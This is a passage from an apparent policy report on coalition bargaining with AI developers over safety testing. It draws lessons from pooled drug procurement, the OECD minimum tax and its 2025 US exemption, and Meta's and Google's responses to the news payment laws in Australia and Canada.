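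Spinraza was the first drug for its disease to be authorised in Europe and had no rival there in 2018, so competition between sellers does not explain the successes well. A better explanation may be that these drugs have very few patients in any one country, so a company saves some trouble by negotiating once for three countries. That gives it a reason to negotiate jointly, but not necessarily to offer a bigger discount. Since the discounts are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether joint talks got a better price than separate ones would have.

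### The EU's COVID-19 vaccines

The EU's joint purchase of COVID-19 vaccines was far larger. The European Commission began negotiating for all 27 member states in June 2020. By the end of 2021, it had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). That is about €15 a dose and ten doses per resident.

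To stop members from bidding against one another, the Commission had them agree not to hold their own talks with any manufacturer it was negotiating with. A country could decline a particular contract but could not seek a better one from the same company.

Some governments still made their own vaccine deals. Hungary bought Russia's Sputnik V and China's Sinopharm vaccine in early 2021, and Slovakia ordered Sputnik V. These purchases didn't break the rule, because the Commission had no contracts with those suppliers. Germany came closer to breaking it. In January 2021 its health ministry confirmed that it had arranged for 30 million extra doses from BioNTech in September 2020, while the Commission was still negotiating with the company. The Commission took no public action against Germany, the EU's largest member and BioNTech's home country.

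The joint purchase protected small countries. Malta and Cyprus had access to the same vaccines as Germany and France, in proportion to their populations, and did not have to outbid them. The joint purchase was less good at getting vaccines quickly. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU started buying later than the UK and the US, and that severe shortages followed in the first half of 2021. The auditors also noted that none of the EU's first eight purchase agreements gave it priority access to doses, although British and American agreements did. Later contracts had clauses and penalties to support on-time delivery.

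The auditors concluded that the Commission had limited leverage to overcome the vaccine shortages when they came. A company with more orders than doses would lose little if a customer left, even one as large as the EU, with its 450 million people. The same is true of an AI developer that is short of computing power.

### How much pooling lowers prices

None of these cases shows what the members would have paid if they had bought separately. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing many purchases of the same drug.

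*Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020) compares what different buyers paid for the same medicine in the same country and year. This was possible because some governments bought a medicine through a central agency while hospitals, regions or private firms also bought it for themselves. The paper uses sales records, mostly from 2015 to 2017, for 40 medicines in the Philippines, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Tunisia, Zambia and the Indian state of Kerala.

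Central agencies paid 40% to 44% less than private buyers, or about 33% less when comparing only products from the same manufacturer. Agencies may also choose central purchasing for the medicines on which they expect to save most, and correcting for this reduced the estimated saving to 15%.

The saving shrank as the number of sellers fell. Economists measure concentration by squaring each seller's market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 100%, two equal sellers 50% and three equal sellers 33%. In the corrected estimate, the advantage of central buying disappeared at a score of 46%. Without the correction, it lasted until 87%. These thresholds are so far apart that neither is very precise, but both estimates show the same pattern. A market in which one AI developer had 60% of sales and two others had 20% each would score 44%.

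This looks bad for a coalition facing a few AI companies. But Dubois and colleagues studied central buying within countries, and mostly medicines that other firms can legally copy as generics. *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Wang and Zahur, 2024) covers buying across borders, using 106 countries' purchases of drugs for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and other infections between 2007 and 2017. The Global Fund, an international health financier, paid for all of them. A country could buy directly from a manufacturer, through the Global Fund's own pool or through a United Nations agency.

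| Purchases compared with buying direct | Saving through the Global Fund's pool | Saving through UN agencies |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 23% |
| Countries buying small amounts of the drug | 43% | 32% |
| Countries buying large amounts | 22% | 17% |
| Markets with more concentrated sellers | 37% | 29% |
| Markets with less concentrated sellers | 20% | 15% |
| Drugs first approved before 1990 | 36% | 29% |
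| Drugs first approved in 1997 or later | 15% | 13% |

These percentages slightly overstate the savings because Wang and Zahur read them directly from a logarithmic scale. A listed 30% is about 26%. International pools saved most where a few sellers dominated the market, while national agencies saved only where they did not, which matches what Dubois and colleagues found. Wang and Zahur suggest that a large international buyer can negotiate lower prices from a dominant seller when a single country cannot.

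These savings are the best evidence here for a coalition of middle powers, but they were smallest for the newest drugs, which are the closest analogy to a frontier model. All the buyers were also low- and middle-income countries. Companies often accept low prices there because they make their profits elsewhere, so Canada or Japan could not expect the same treatment. Orders through the Global Fund's pool took about 105 days longer, partly because the Fund held them until it had enough to qualify for a discount. An AI developer may have replaced its model in that time.

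### How secret discounts keep buyers apart

Many governments decide what to pay for a drug by looking at prices abroad, a practice known as international reference pricing. This makes a company less willing to give anyone a discount, since a price cut in Belgium could lead to cuts in every country that uses Belgium as a reference. Governments may therefore benefit less from other countries' bargaining than they expect.

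Companies get around this by keeping the list price high and secretly refunding part of it. Suppose a drug's list price is €100 in both Belgium and Austria, but Belgium pays €60 after its rebate and Austria pays €75. Both health ministers can announce that they got a large discount, and neither knows who did better. For the two countries to demand €60 together, Belgium would have to reveal its price, which its contract forbids, and it might lose its discount.

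Secrecy makes it hard for buyers to find out whether they would gain by negotiating together, and it hides any side deal that one of them has made. In December 2020 Eva De Bleeker, a Belgian junior minister, posted the EU's agreed prices for COVID-19 vaccines on Twitter. They ranged from €1.78 a dose for AstraZeneca's to $18 for Moderna's. The post was soon deleted, and the Commission later released the contracts with the prices blacked out.

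PAHO instead publishes its prices and promises in its manual that members will pay the published amount. Members can then see that they are all getting the same deal. But other buyers can see the prices too, so a company may refuse a low price that it would have accepted in private.

In an AI agreement, the secret part would probably be the terms of access to models. One government's testers might get a version of a model without safeguards while another's get only the ordinary product, and each might have promised not to discuss its access. A coalition could prevent this by asking developers to publish the terms, even if the test results had to stay secret.

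### When the home state takes the companies' side

The United States once helped the buyers by contributing to the early capital of PAHO's vaccine fund, but it has been less supportive of countries that push for lower prices on patented drugs. In January 2007 Thailand issued a compulsory licence for an HIV drug made by the American company Abbott, allowing other firms to supply copies without Abbott's consent. Abbott had been asking a group of 40 developing countries for $2,200 a year per patient, and Moon and colleagues report that it then cut the price to $1,000. But Abbott also withdrew its applications to sell several new drugs in Thailand, and within months the US government added Thailand to a list of countries it accused of protecting patents poorly.

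In 2025 the US government went further and tried to raise what other rich countries pay. In an executive order on 12 May, President Trump told drug companies to offer Americans the "most-favoured-nation" price, meaning the lowest price in comparable countries, and told trade officials to act against foreign governments that kept their own prices low. In July he sent 17 companies a list of demands, and 16 of them had made agreements with the administration by mid-January 2026. Pfizer, the first to agree, got a three-year exemption from the drug tariffs that Trump was threatening. Most of the detailed terms are confidential.

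The US government's new pricing scheme for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, compares drug prices with those in Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland, all middle powers by the definition used here. A discount to any of these countries now costs a drug company more, because it can also lower the price Medicaid pays. If a company sells one million packs a year in Britain and six million to Medicaid, every £1 off the British price could cost it £7 million instead of £1 million. It may then prefer to lose the British sale.

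The economists Pierre Dubois, Ashvin Gandhi and Shoshana Vasserman had simulated what would happen if the US capped its drug prices at those paid in other countries. They found that prices would generally rise much more in those countries than they would fall in the US. Companies soon began to raise prices abroad, as the economists had predicted. In August 2025 Eli Lilly announced that it would raise the British list price of its weight-loss drug Mounjaro by up to 170%, although the health service kept its existing terms.

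Britain made its own arrangement with Washington, announced on 1 December 2025. Its main terms were:

- Britain would pay 25% more for new medicines. The body that decides which treatments the health service in England should cover would raise its usual limit from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 for each additional year of healthy life.
- Britain would cap at 15% the share of their sales of newer medicines that companies have to pay back to the health service. The rate had been about 23% in 2025.
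- The United States would exempt British medicines from its drug tariffs, and would not open a trade case over British drug prices during Trump's term.

British ministers expected the higher prices to cost about £1 billion by 2029. The tariff exemption was valuable because the EU and Japan had settled for a ceiling of 15% on their drugs. But the side deal, which came from the home state rather than from the companies, also took Britain, one of the eight reference countries, out of any common resistance. The American government could then ask the other seven to match Britain's price increase.

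The United States acted because its government believed Americans were paying for other countries' discounts. It could not make quite the same complaint about a safety test, which would protect Americans too. But it might still object that foreign governments were delaying American products. By 2025 it had shown that it would use tariffs to change even a domestic policy such as what a health service pays for medicine.

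### From cheaper drugs to safer models

Almost everything PAHO offers goes only to its members. If Chile leaves PAHO's fund, it loses the fund's price, so members have a good reason to stay. Members of an AI coalition would have less reason to stay, because most of what they would win from a safety test goes to everyone. Such a coalition would therefore be harder to hold together than PAHO's long life suggests.

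However, a developer has less reason to resist sharing a test's results with more countries than a drug company has to resist giving more countries a discount. The developer pays for the test only once, and may avoid paying for separate tests if more countries accept the results. An equal-treatment clause, which put PAHO in conflict with the poorest buyers, would do much less harm for safety tests.

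Beneluxa's joint assessments are a closer model for bargaining with AI developers than its price talks. Experts from several countries examine the same evidence from a company and write a single report, and each government then makes its own decision. The assessments have continued even when they did not immediately lead to a joint price. In 2024 Belgium and the Netherlands completed one on Hemgenix, a gene therapy for haemophilia. Since January 2025 the EU has required joint clinical assessments for new cancer drugs and gene therapies. Sharing evaluators also gives each government a benefit it would lose by leaving the group.

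The most important difference is that governments did not have to bargain for evidence about drugs. In most countries a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has seen its trial results and approved it, and the regulator can inspect the factory and ask for more tests. Governments therefore don't need to threaten a ban to get this evidence. The United States, the largest market, has the same rule, so a company that refused to run trials would have almost nowhere to sell.

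Frontier AI reached the market without such a rule. A government that applied one to models already in use would have to threaten to take them away from people who depend on them, and developers would have little reason to believe that threat. Applying the rule only to new models would be easier. Customers could keep using the existing version while the new one was tested, much as patients stay on an older drug until a regulator approves the new one.

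## Tax: the attempt to tax technology companies together

Medicine regulators can insist on trial results partly because the United States does too, but tax authorities lacked American support when they tried to collect more from American technology companies. They responded with a rule that members could apply whether or not the companies' home state agreed. This rule is the closest existing model for a safety coalition that has to work without American support, but the United States obtained an exemption from it in 2025.

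### Selling where a company has no office

For about a century, tax treaties have generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a base there, such as an office or factory. Suppose an American company sells €1 billion of online adverts to French businesses and makes a profit of €200 million. A subsidiary in Ireland signs the contracts, and the Paris office, which only advises customers, reports a profit of €5 million. France taxes that €5 million at 25% and collects €1.25 million. It cannot tax the other €195 million the company earned from French customers.

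In 2019 France introduced a 3% digital services tax on large technology companies' revenue from users in the country. In the example, it would bring in €30 million, or 15% of the company's profit. The tax is crude because it ignores costs, so a company that made only €50 million on the same sales would lose 60% of its profit. Britain followed in 2020 with a 2% tax on search engines, social media sites and online marketplaces. ABC News' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026) describes the British tax as falling mainly on large international companies.

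The US government investigated these taxes under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that burden American commerce. It announced tariffs on France and six other countries, then suspended them while talks continued. The national taxes had given the United States a reason to negotiate, and in October 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States, agreed on a plan drawn up through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. European governments promised to drop their digital taxes once the first part of the plan took effect, and the United States dropped its tariffs.

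### Why Pillar One needed the United States

Pillar One, the part meant to replace digital taxes, would have let countries tax some of the profits of about 100 companies according to where their customers were. It covered companies with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. The countries where those customers were could have taxed a quarter of the profit above that 10%.

If a company has revenue of €100 billion and a profit of €30 billion, the first €10 billion of profit is still taxed in the same countries as before. A quarter of the remaining €20 billion, or €5 billion, is divided among countries according to the company's sales in each. A country with 4% of the sales could tax €200 million of profit, and at a rate of 25% it would collect €50 million.

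Countries could do this only by changing their existing tax treaties, so Pillar One needed a new treaty. The draft, published in 2023, would take effect once at least 30 countries, together holding at least 600 of 999 points, had ratified it. The points reflected where the affected companies had their headquarters. The United States had 486 and all other countries together had 513, so the treaty could not take effect without US ratification.

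This minimum-participation clause was sensible, because other governments did not want to give up their digital taxes for a treaty that left out Google and Amazon. But ratification in the United States takes two-thirds of the Senate, and senators would mostly have been voting to let other countries tax American companies. Governments missed their own June 2024 deadline for signing the treaty. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States.

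### How Pillar Two collects tax that others leave uncollected

Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15% in each country where a multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million operates. Each government could pass the rules as ordinary domestic law, without a treaty, and the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea were among those that did.

Suppose a technology group has its head office in a state that has not adopted the rules. A subsidiary on a low-tax island earns $100 million and pays $5 million in tax. The minimum would be $15 million, so $10 million is missing. (The real calculation first subtracts an allowance for staff and buildings on the island.) Governments can collect the $10 million in a fixed order:

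1. The island can charge it, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If the island does not, the head company's home state can charge it, under the income inclusion rule.
3. If the home state does not either, other participating countries where the group has staff or property can divide it among themselves, under the undertaxed profits rule.

Half of the division depends on where the group's employees work and half on where it keeps its physical assets, counting only the countries that apply the rule:

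country's share = ½ × share of employees + ½ × share of physical assets

If the group has 3,000 employees and $200 million of assets in Japan, and 1,000 employees and $300 million of assets in France, Japan's share is ½ × 75% + ½ × 40% = 57.5%. France gets the other 42.5%. Each country can collect its share by not letting the local subsidiary deduct some of its costs, which raises the subsidiary's tax bill.

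| Who applies the rules (the island does not) | Home state collects | Japan collects | France collects | Company's extra tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan and France | 0 | $5.75 million | $4.25 million | $10 million |
| Japan only | 0 | $10 million | 0 | $10 million |
| Home state, Japan and France | $10 million | 0 | 0 | $10 million |

Once Japan applies the rule, the company pays $10 million whatever other countries do. If its home state stays out, the company saves nothing and the money goes to foreign governments. If France drops out, it loses $4.25 million and Japan gains the same amount. Countries that stay out lose money, so they have little to gain from free riding, unlike in the environmental treaties discussed earlier. The island has the same incentive to take part, because its low rate no longer attracts companies if another government charges the difference.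 Bermuda, which had long had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals in 2025.

Pillar One gave the United States no comparable incentive to join. Joining it would have cost the United States revenue, while joining Pillar Two would have let it keep revenue that other countries could otherwise claim. Countries waiting for Pillar One could still charge digital services taxes, but a company's home state could not recover that revenue by joining.

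The undertaxed profits rule has a gap because a government can collect the tax only from a local subsidiary. If the group in the example had customers in Japan but no staff or property there, Japan would collect nothing.

### Section 899 and the G7 exemption

The rule could also apply to profits that an American company earned in the United States. If research credits from Congress lowered a company's tax on $100 million of American profit to $12 million, other countries could claim the $3 million needed to reach the 15% minimum. Many Republicans objected that foreign governments would be cancelling tax breaks that Congress had granted. A temporary exemption protected profits in a group's home country if the corporate tax rate there was at least 20%, so American profits qualified, at a rate of 21%. But the exemption covered only financial years beginning by the end of 2025, which set a deadline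 for resolving the dispute.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing Section 899, soon known as the "revenge tax". It targeted what the bill called "unfair foreign taxes", including the undertaxed profits rule and digital services taxes. EY's *G7 statement on Global Minimum Tax (Pillar Two); Canada rescinds tax* uses the same phrase for the wider American complaint. Investors and companies from a country with one of these taxes would have paid more tax on income from the United States, with the rate rising by five percentage points a year. Someone who paid 15% on dividends from American shares would have paid 20% in the first year and 25% in the second.

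Like the rule it was meant to defeat, Section 899 would have applied automatically, and each country could have escaped it by repealing its own tax, whatever its partners did. It would also have hurt the United States by discouraging foreign investment, and Wall Street lobbied against it. Other governments could have waited to see whether the Senate would pass it.

The US Treasury announced an agreement with the other G7 countries on 26 June 2025, about five weeks after the House vote, and the G7 published its principles on 28 June, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The G7 statement describes a "side-by-side" system that exempts groups with an American parent from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, in recognition of the minimum taxes the United States already has. The tax research body IBFD quotes the G7 as calling the removal of Section 899 "crucial to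 this overall understanding". The Senate then took Section 899 out of the bill.

The American minimum tax is looser than Pillar Two because it applies to a company's foreign profits as a whole. Suppose a group pays 28% on $100 million earned in one country and nothing on $100 million earned in another. Its average tax rate is 14%, roughly enough under the 2025 American rules to owe nothing more at home. Under Pillar Two, it would owe up to $15 million on the untaxed profits.

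### Canada gives up its digital tax

Canada held the G7 presidency that year and had its own dispute with Washington over its 3% digital services tax. The tax applied to revenue going back to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump announced that he was "terminating ALL discussions on Trade with Canada" (The Nightly, *Canada rescinds Digital Services Tax after Trump cuts off US trade talks*).

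Two days later, Canada withdrew the tax, saying this would support talks on a new economic and security partnership (Department of Finance Canada, *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations*, 2025). According to the fuller text of the announcement on the Canadian Society of Customs Brokers (CSCB) site, the government stopped the collection due the next day, promised a law to repeal the tax, and repeated that it had always preferred a multilateral agreement. In return, the two leaders agreed to resume negotiations, aiming for a deal by 21 July.

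Canada and the United States had not reached a deal by that date. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%. Canada had already given up its tax in exchange for talks, so it could not offer that concession again.

Canada was in a weak position because it sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. It also faced the threat alone. The OECD plan did not commit members to help a country that suffered retaliation, and Canada's digital tax was a national measure outside the plan anyway. The episode fits Prime Minister Carney's warning at Davos seven months later about mid-sized countries negotiating individually with a great power.

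### The package of January 2026

On 5 January 2026 the wider group of 147 jurisdictions working through the OECD (Danes 2026, *Pillar Two*) turned the G7's principles into detailed rules. The exemption works as a "safe harbour", a condition that lets a company treat the extra tax as zero. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the justification was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

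The accounting network RSM reports that the exemption covers financial years from 1 January 2026, and that only the United States qualified when the package came out. Each country still has to adopt the exemption in its own rules, and the EU has confirmed that it will apply it, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026). Other countries may apply for the same treatment, and the group will reassess the arrangement by 2029, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

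Critics can fairly call this a collapse. The group built a rule to use when a home state refused to take part, then agreed not to use it when the most important one refused. The other six G7 members agreed to the exemption in principle, and the remaining countries accepted it six months later. The exemption also covered the companies whose low tax bills had done most to prompt the effort. Pillar One, which would have moved taxing rights to their customers' countries, had already stalled.

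But much of the minimum tax survived. A Japanese or German group still must pay at least 15% in each country where it operates. American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes abroad, and the accountancy firm Grant Thornton points out that the package does not exempt them from the full rules for 2024 and 2025. If the island in the example introduces its own top-up tax, it can collect the $10 million from an American company as well as a French one.

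The island now has less reason to charge a top-up tax. Before the exemption, an American group would have owed the money somewhere, so the island lost no business by charging it. Now a group may save money by moving its profits to a place without the tax. Many low-tax countries have already passed these taxes and may like the revenue, so the taxes could disappear only gradually. Companies in other countries may also add pressure, because they have to follow stricter rules than their American competitors and can ask their own governments to seek an exemption.

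The coalition kept a minimum tax rate, though with a large exception, and failed to give countries a share of the profits that companies make from customers there. Taxes that each government charges on profits earned in its own territory survived best, but the coalition lost the power to make up for another state's refusal.

### Who still has a digital tax

European governments had promised to drop their taxes once Pillar One took effect, but it never did. By the end of 2026, the main cases stood as follows.

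| Country or bloc | Digital tax | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% | withdrawn in June 2025 |
| France | 3%, since 2019 | kept, despite a threat to French wine in June 2026 |
| Italy and Spain | 3% each | kept |
| United Kingdom | 2%, since 2020 | kept, but the government signalled in August 2026 that it might reconsider |
| European Union | 3% proposed | under discussion for the 2028–2034 budget |

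These governments want the revenue, but they also make an argument about fairness. When Britain introduced its tax, the government argued that companies' profits were being taxed in one place while users created value in another. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American lobby group, calls such taxes discriminatory in a July report that also counts their cost (CCIA, 2026). Few European firms are large enough to owe them, but the thresholds apply regardless of nationality. Customers also bear part of the cost. Google, for example, adds a 2% charge to adverts shown in Britain.

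EU members also have more protection than Canada did. France sends less than a tenth of its goods exports to the United States. The EU conducts trade policy for all 27 members, so a tariff on French goods could bring a response from the whole bloc.

That protection came under strain in 2026. In mid-June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne, and on 26 June he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed a digital tax on American companies. He added that the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals" (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). The EU had given final approval to its trade deal with the United States only the day before. The European Commission replied that it would respond "swiftly and decisively". A threat to override signed agreements is frightening, but it also gives governments less reason to concede, because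 a government that gives up its tax for a trade deal cannot be sure the United States will honour the deal.

Britain, outside the EU, seemed less firm. Trump had already threatened it with a "big tariff" in April (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In August the Trump administration warned that the 100% threat was "not a bluff", and the British government indicated that it might reconsider its tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). In September campaigners wrote to ministers, urging them to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK, 2026, *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax*).

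Such a tariff is harder to impose than to announce. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's earlier worldwide tariffs, and his administration has been rebuilding them under other laws (Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Targets China, EU with New Tariffs Citing Overcapacity*). Section 301 requires an investigation first. The US Trade Representative opened one into manufacturing capacity on 11 March 2026 and did not announce findings against 14 economies until 25 November. The complaint is factory overcapacity, not digital taxes (USTR, 2026). The proposed rates for the EU and Japan are 15%. None of the proposed tariffs has taken effect, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by 5 January 2027 (Newsroom America, 2026, *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies*). In July Trump also announced an investigation into EU fines on technology companies, which is part of the dispute over Europe's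 digital rules.

Retaliation of this kind divides the country it targets. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), observed that Section 301 widens the dispute, with losses falling on exporters who have little to do with technology. A French winemaker gains almost nothing from a tax on Google and could lose the American market because of it.

The EU itself is split. Euronews' *EU budget* (2026) reports that on 21 November António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a 3% levy on digital services to help fund the next long-term budget. According to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026), the levy would apply to companies with at least €50 million of digital revenue in the EU and more than €750 million worldwide, and talks on the detailed law are planned for 2027. Teresa Ribera, the EU's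 competition commissioner, called the sum a small amount for the companies and urged leaders not to back down, according to a summary in *#數位稅 新聞* on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網.

Ireland has promised to oppose the levy. In Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026), Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, called it "self-defeating" to damage businesses' ability to compete and employ people. Google, Meta and Apple have their European headquarters in Ireland and pay a lot of tax there. EU tax laws need every member's consent, so Ireland can block the levy alone. Its opposition helped to stop a similar proposal in 2019.

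### A backstop for safety tests

An AI version of the undertaxed profits rule would start with a common standard for testing models. If a developer's home state required a test that met the standard, other members would accept the result. If the home state required no such test, each member's law would automatically charge the developer a percentage of its local sales of untested models, and the money would pay for evaluators. The United States could end the charge by requiring such a test, and developers would have a reason to ask Congress to do so.

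If a third of Anthropic's revenue still came from abroad, a 3% charge on that revenue would have raised about $330 million for the first nine months of 2026. A coalition covering half of those foreign sales would have collected about $165 million, probably well above the cost of having outsiders test a few new models. But if customers had no good alternative, the company might pass the charge on to them and decline the tests.

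A more basic difficulty is that a charge on an untested model brings in money but leaves the model untested. Japan, by contrast, has the money it wanted when it collects tax that another country left uncollected. Members could use money from the charge to examine the version sold to the public, but they would need the developer's help to test one without safeguards. The exception is a model whose weights anyone can download, as with many Chinese models. A government can test such a model fully without asking anyone, though only after release.

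As another backstop, a member's law could require courts to presume that an untested model was at fault when it contributed to serious harm, unless the developer showed otherwise. Victims would bring the cases, so a minister could not easily trade them away in a tariff negotiation. The law would need to cover local resellers to reach a developer with no assets in the country. Like the charge, the law would give the developer a reason to accept a test but could not force it to.

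Neither design would prevent retaliation. The Trump administration would probably see a charge on AI sales as much like a digital services tax. A coalition could reduce the risk by copying the domestic top-up taxes, which survived the 2025 settlement, and applying the same condition to every model sold in its territory, including those of Mistral AI and Cohere. This condition would not cover models that a developer uses only in its home country. A charge for those models would be closer to the undertaxed profits rule, because it would penalise a company for what its own government allows.

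## News payments: Meta and Google in Australia and Canada

A developer that dislikes a country's charge or safety condition can also stop selling there, or withdraw only the product affected. The best evidence of when a technology company will do this comes from a dispute over news. Australia in 2021 and Canada in 2023 told Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pay local publishers for the news on their services. The two governments made nearly the same demands, but separately. Google threatened to withdraw services from both countries but eventually paid in both. Meta paid in Australia for about three years, but in Canada it has blocked news since August 2023.

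### A week without news in Australia

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code aimed to correct an imbalance in bargaining power between publishers and platforms, according to the Australian Treasury's *Parliament passes News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021). The treasurer could "designate" a platform, which would then have to negotiate with any registered news business that asked. If the talks failed, arbitrators would have to choose one of the two sides' final offers. For example, if a publisher asked for A$50 million, the platform offered A$10 million and the arbitrators thought A$25 million was fair, they would pick the platform's offer because it was closer. The publisher would have done better to ask for A$35 million.

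The code covered only platforms that carried news, so a company could escape it by removing all news. In January 2021 Google threatened to go further and withdraw its search engine from Australia. Microsoft told the government that its search engine, Bing, would stay and accept the code. By mid-February Google was signing deals with the largest publishers.

Facebook (now Meta) removed news on 18 February. It also blocked pages belonging to health departments, emergency services and charities, days before Australia began vaccinating people against COVID-19. On 23 February it agreed to restore news in exchange for amendments to the code. Parliament passed the code two days later, with a review due within a year (Reuters, *Australian parliament passes news media bargaining code*, 2021).

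The most important amendment required the treasurer to consider, before designating a platform, whether it had already supported Australian news through its own deals. Other amendments gave platforms a month's notice of designation and added a period of mediation before arbitration. Facebook could now avoid arbitration by paying publishers of its choice. The government never designated either company, but the possibility of designation was enough to get them to pay publishers. Rod Sims, who headed the competition regulator at the time, put the value of the deals at more than A$200 million a year. Press reports put Meta's share at about A$70 million, though the terms were confidential.

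The arrangement lasted only as long as the contracts. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew them, saying that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta could then have removed news again. When it made the announcement, Meta had been blocking news in Canada for seven months.

### Canada's law and the block that stayed

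Canada's Online News Act, which became law in June 2023, also provided for arbitration if talks failed, and offered an exemption to platforms that made acceptable arrangements of their own. Officials estimated that Google would pay about C$172 million a year and Meta C$62 million. Google threatened to remove links to Canadian news from its search results, then agreed in November to pay C$100 million a year, 58% of the estimate, in return for an exemption. The money goes to a single body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, which shares it among news outlets. The five-year deal expires in 2029, according to the media-policy blog post *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026).

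Meta began blocking news for its Canadian users on 1 August 2023. The federal government stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram, but this cost Meta only about C$10 million a year. Meta kept the block in place during that month's wildfires, although ministers asked it to let people share local reports.

Meta was still blocking news in Canada more than three years later, according to *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026). The block is not complete. Some smaller outlets still post news agency stories every day, according to howardalaw, who also writes that the broadcasting regulator had left a legal challenge to Meta's conduct undecided for 290 days.

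The law has since become part of Canada's trade dispute with the United States. *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (The Canadian Press, 2026) cites a November 2026 Politico report that Meta and the government had been close to a deal before trade talks collapsed in August. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two jobs at the Collective. In return, it would have received an exemption like Google's, apparently without a payment like Google's C$100 million. The report relied on one unnamed official, and the culture minister would not discuss it. But Meta's Canadian policy director had said in an interview that trade talks would "very likely" settle the matter, as quoted in Heer's *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (2026). Canada had already given up its digital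 services tax in 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States.

Publishers and journalists do not all want the same thing. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from the union's president, opposed any deal with Meta that brought in less than Google's C$100 million. Some outlets would prefer to have their free distribution back. The government has also been paying more itself, with about C$1.5 billion in new or renewed support for culture and news in the 2026 budget. Geist (2026) argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that taxpayers are now funding what the government once expected the platforms to fund.

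### Who lost from the Canadian block

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, compared Canadian news outlets' social media activity before Meta's news block with their activity a year into it. *Old News, New Reality* (2024) reported that the outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. They did not offset this loss on other platforms, so their total social media engagement fell by 43%. About 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media had stopped posting.

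The fall of 85% is close to what a block would produce by definition. The fall of 43% is more informative because it shows that readers did not simply follow the outlets to other services. But the comparison did not include a similar country without a block, and engagement measures neither revenue nor visits to an outlet's own website. Unifor counts 142 local outlets that closed over five years, but that period began before the block, when local news was already in decline.

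Meta seems to have lost very little. Similarweb, a web analytics firm, estimated that the number of Canadians using Facebook each day and the time they spent on it were about the same in August 2023 as before, but those figures cover only the first weeks of the block. An earlier Observatory report, *When Journalism is Turned Off* (2024), looked at about 40,000 posts and helps explain why people stayed. In political groups, users reacted far more often to images, including screenshots of news stories, and these reactions roughly replaced the ones that news links had attracted. A year after the block began, fewer than a quarter of Canadians knew about it.

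Meta's continued blocking of news is also evidence that the block has not cost it much more than the C$62 million a year that officials expected it to pay. If it had, Meta would probably have sought a deal like Google's.

### Why Google paid and Meta left

A search engine can't easily drop news. Google said it earned only about A$10 million a year from adverts beside news-related searches in Australia, yet it agreed to pay publishers many times that. Someone who can't find reports of a bushfire on Google may switch to Bing and stay there to search for insurance or a new car, the kinds of searches that bring in the advertising money. People use Facebook largely for friends and groups they can't easily find elsewhere, so Facebook can drop news without losing its users.

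Google has also withdrawn when it could remove one product without removing others. In 2014 it closed Google News, a separate page of headlines, in Spain because of a law requiring payment, and did not reopen it until 2022. Its search engine stayed available there throughout.

Google's own test suggests that even search may depend less on news than this explanation implies. In late 2024, Google hid European publishers' news from 1% of users in eight EU countries for about two and a half months. It reported no measurable change in advertising revenue and a fall of less than 1% in daily use. Google benefits from a low figure because publishers use such estimates to work out what they are owed. A short test may also miss people who would switch gradually. But if the result is about right, Google must have had other reasons to pay, probably including competition law. In 2020, France's competition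 authority had ordered Google to negotiate with publishers after it responded to a new copyright law by cutting the excerpts it displayed. Removing news from a dominant search engine could have brought more such cases.

Both companies also had to consider which country would ask for payments next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that paying publishers costs a company 60 in each country and blocking news costs it 80.

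| Situation | Cost of paying | Cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| One country asks, and no other would follow | 60 | 80 |
| One country asks; paying would lead five more to ask, and blocking would deter them | 360 | 80 |
| Six countries ask together | 360 | 480 |

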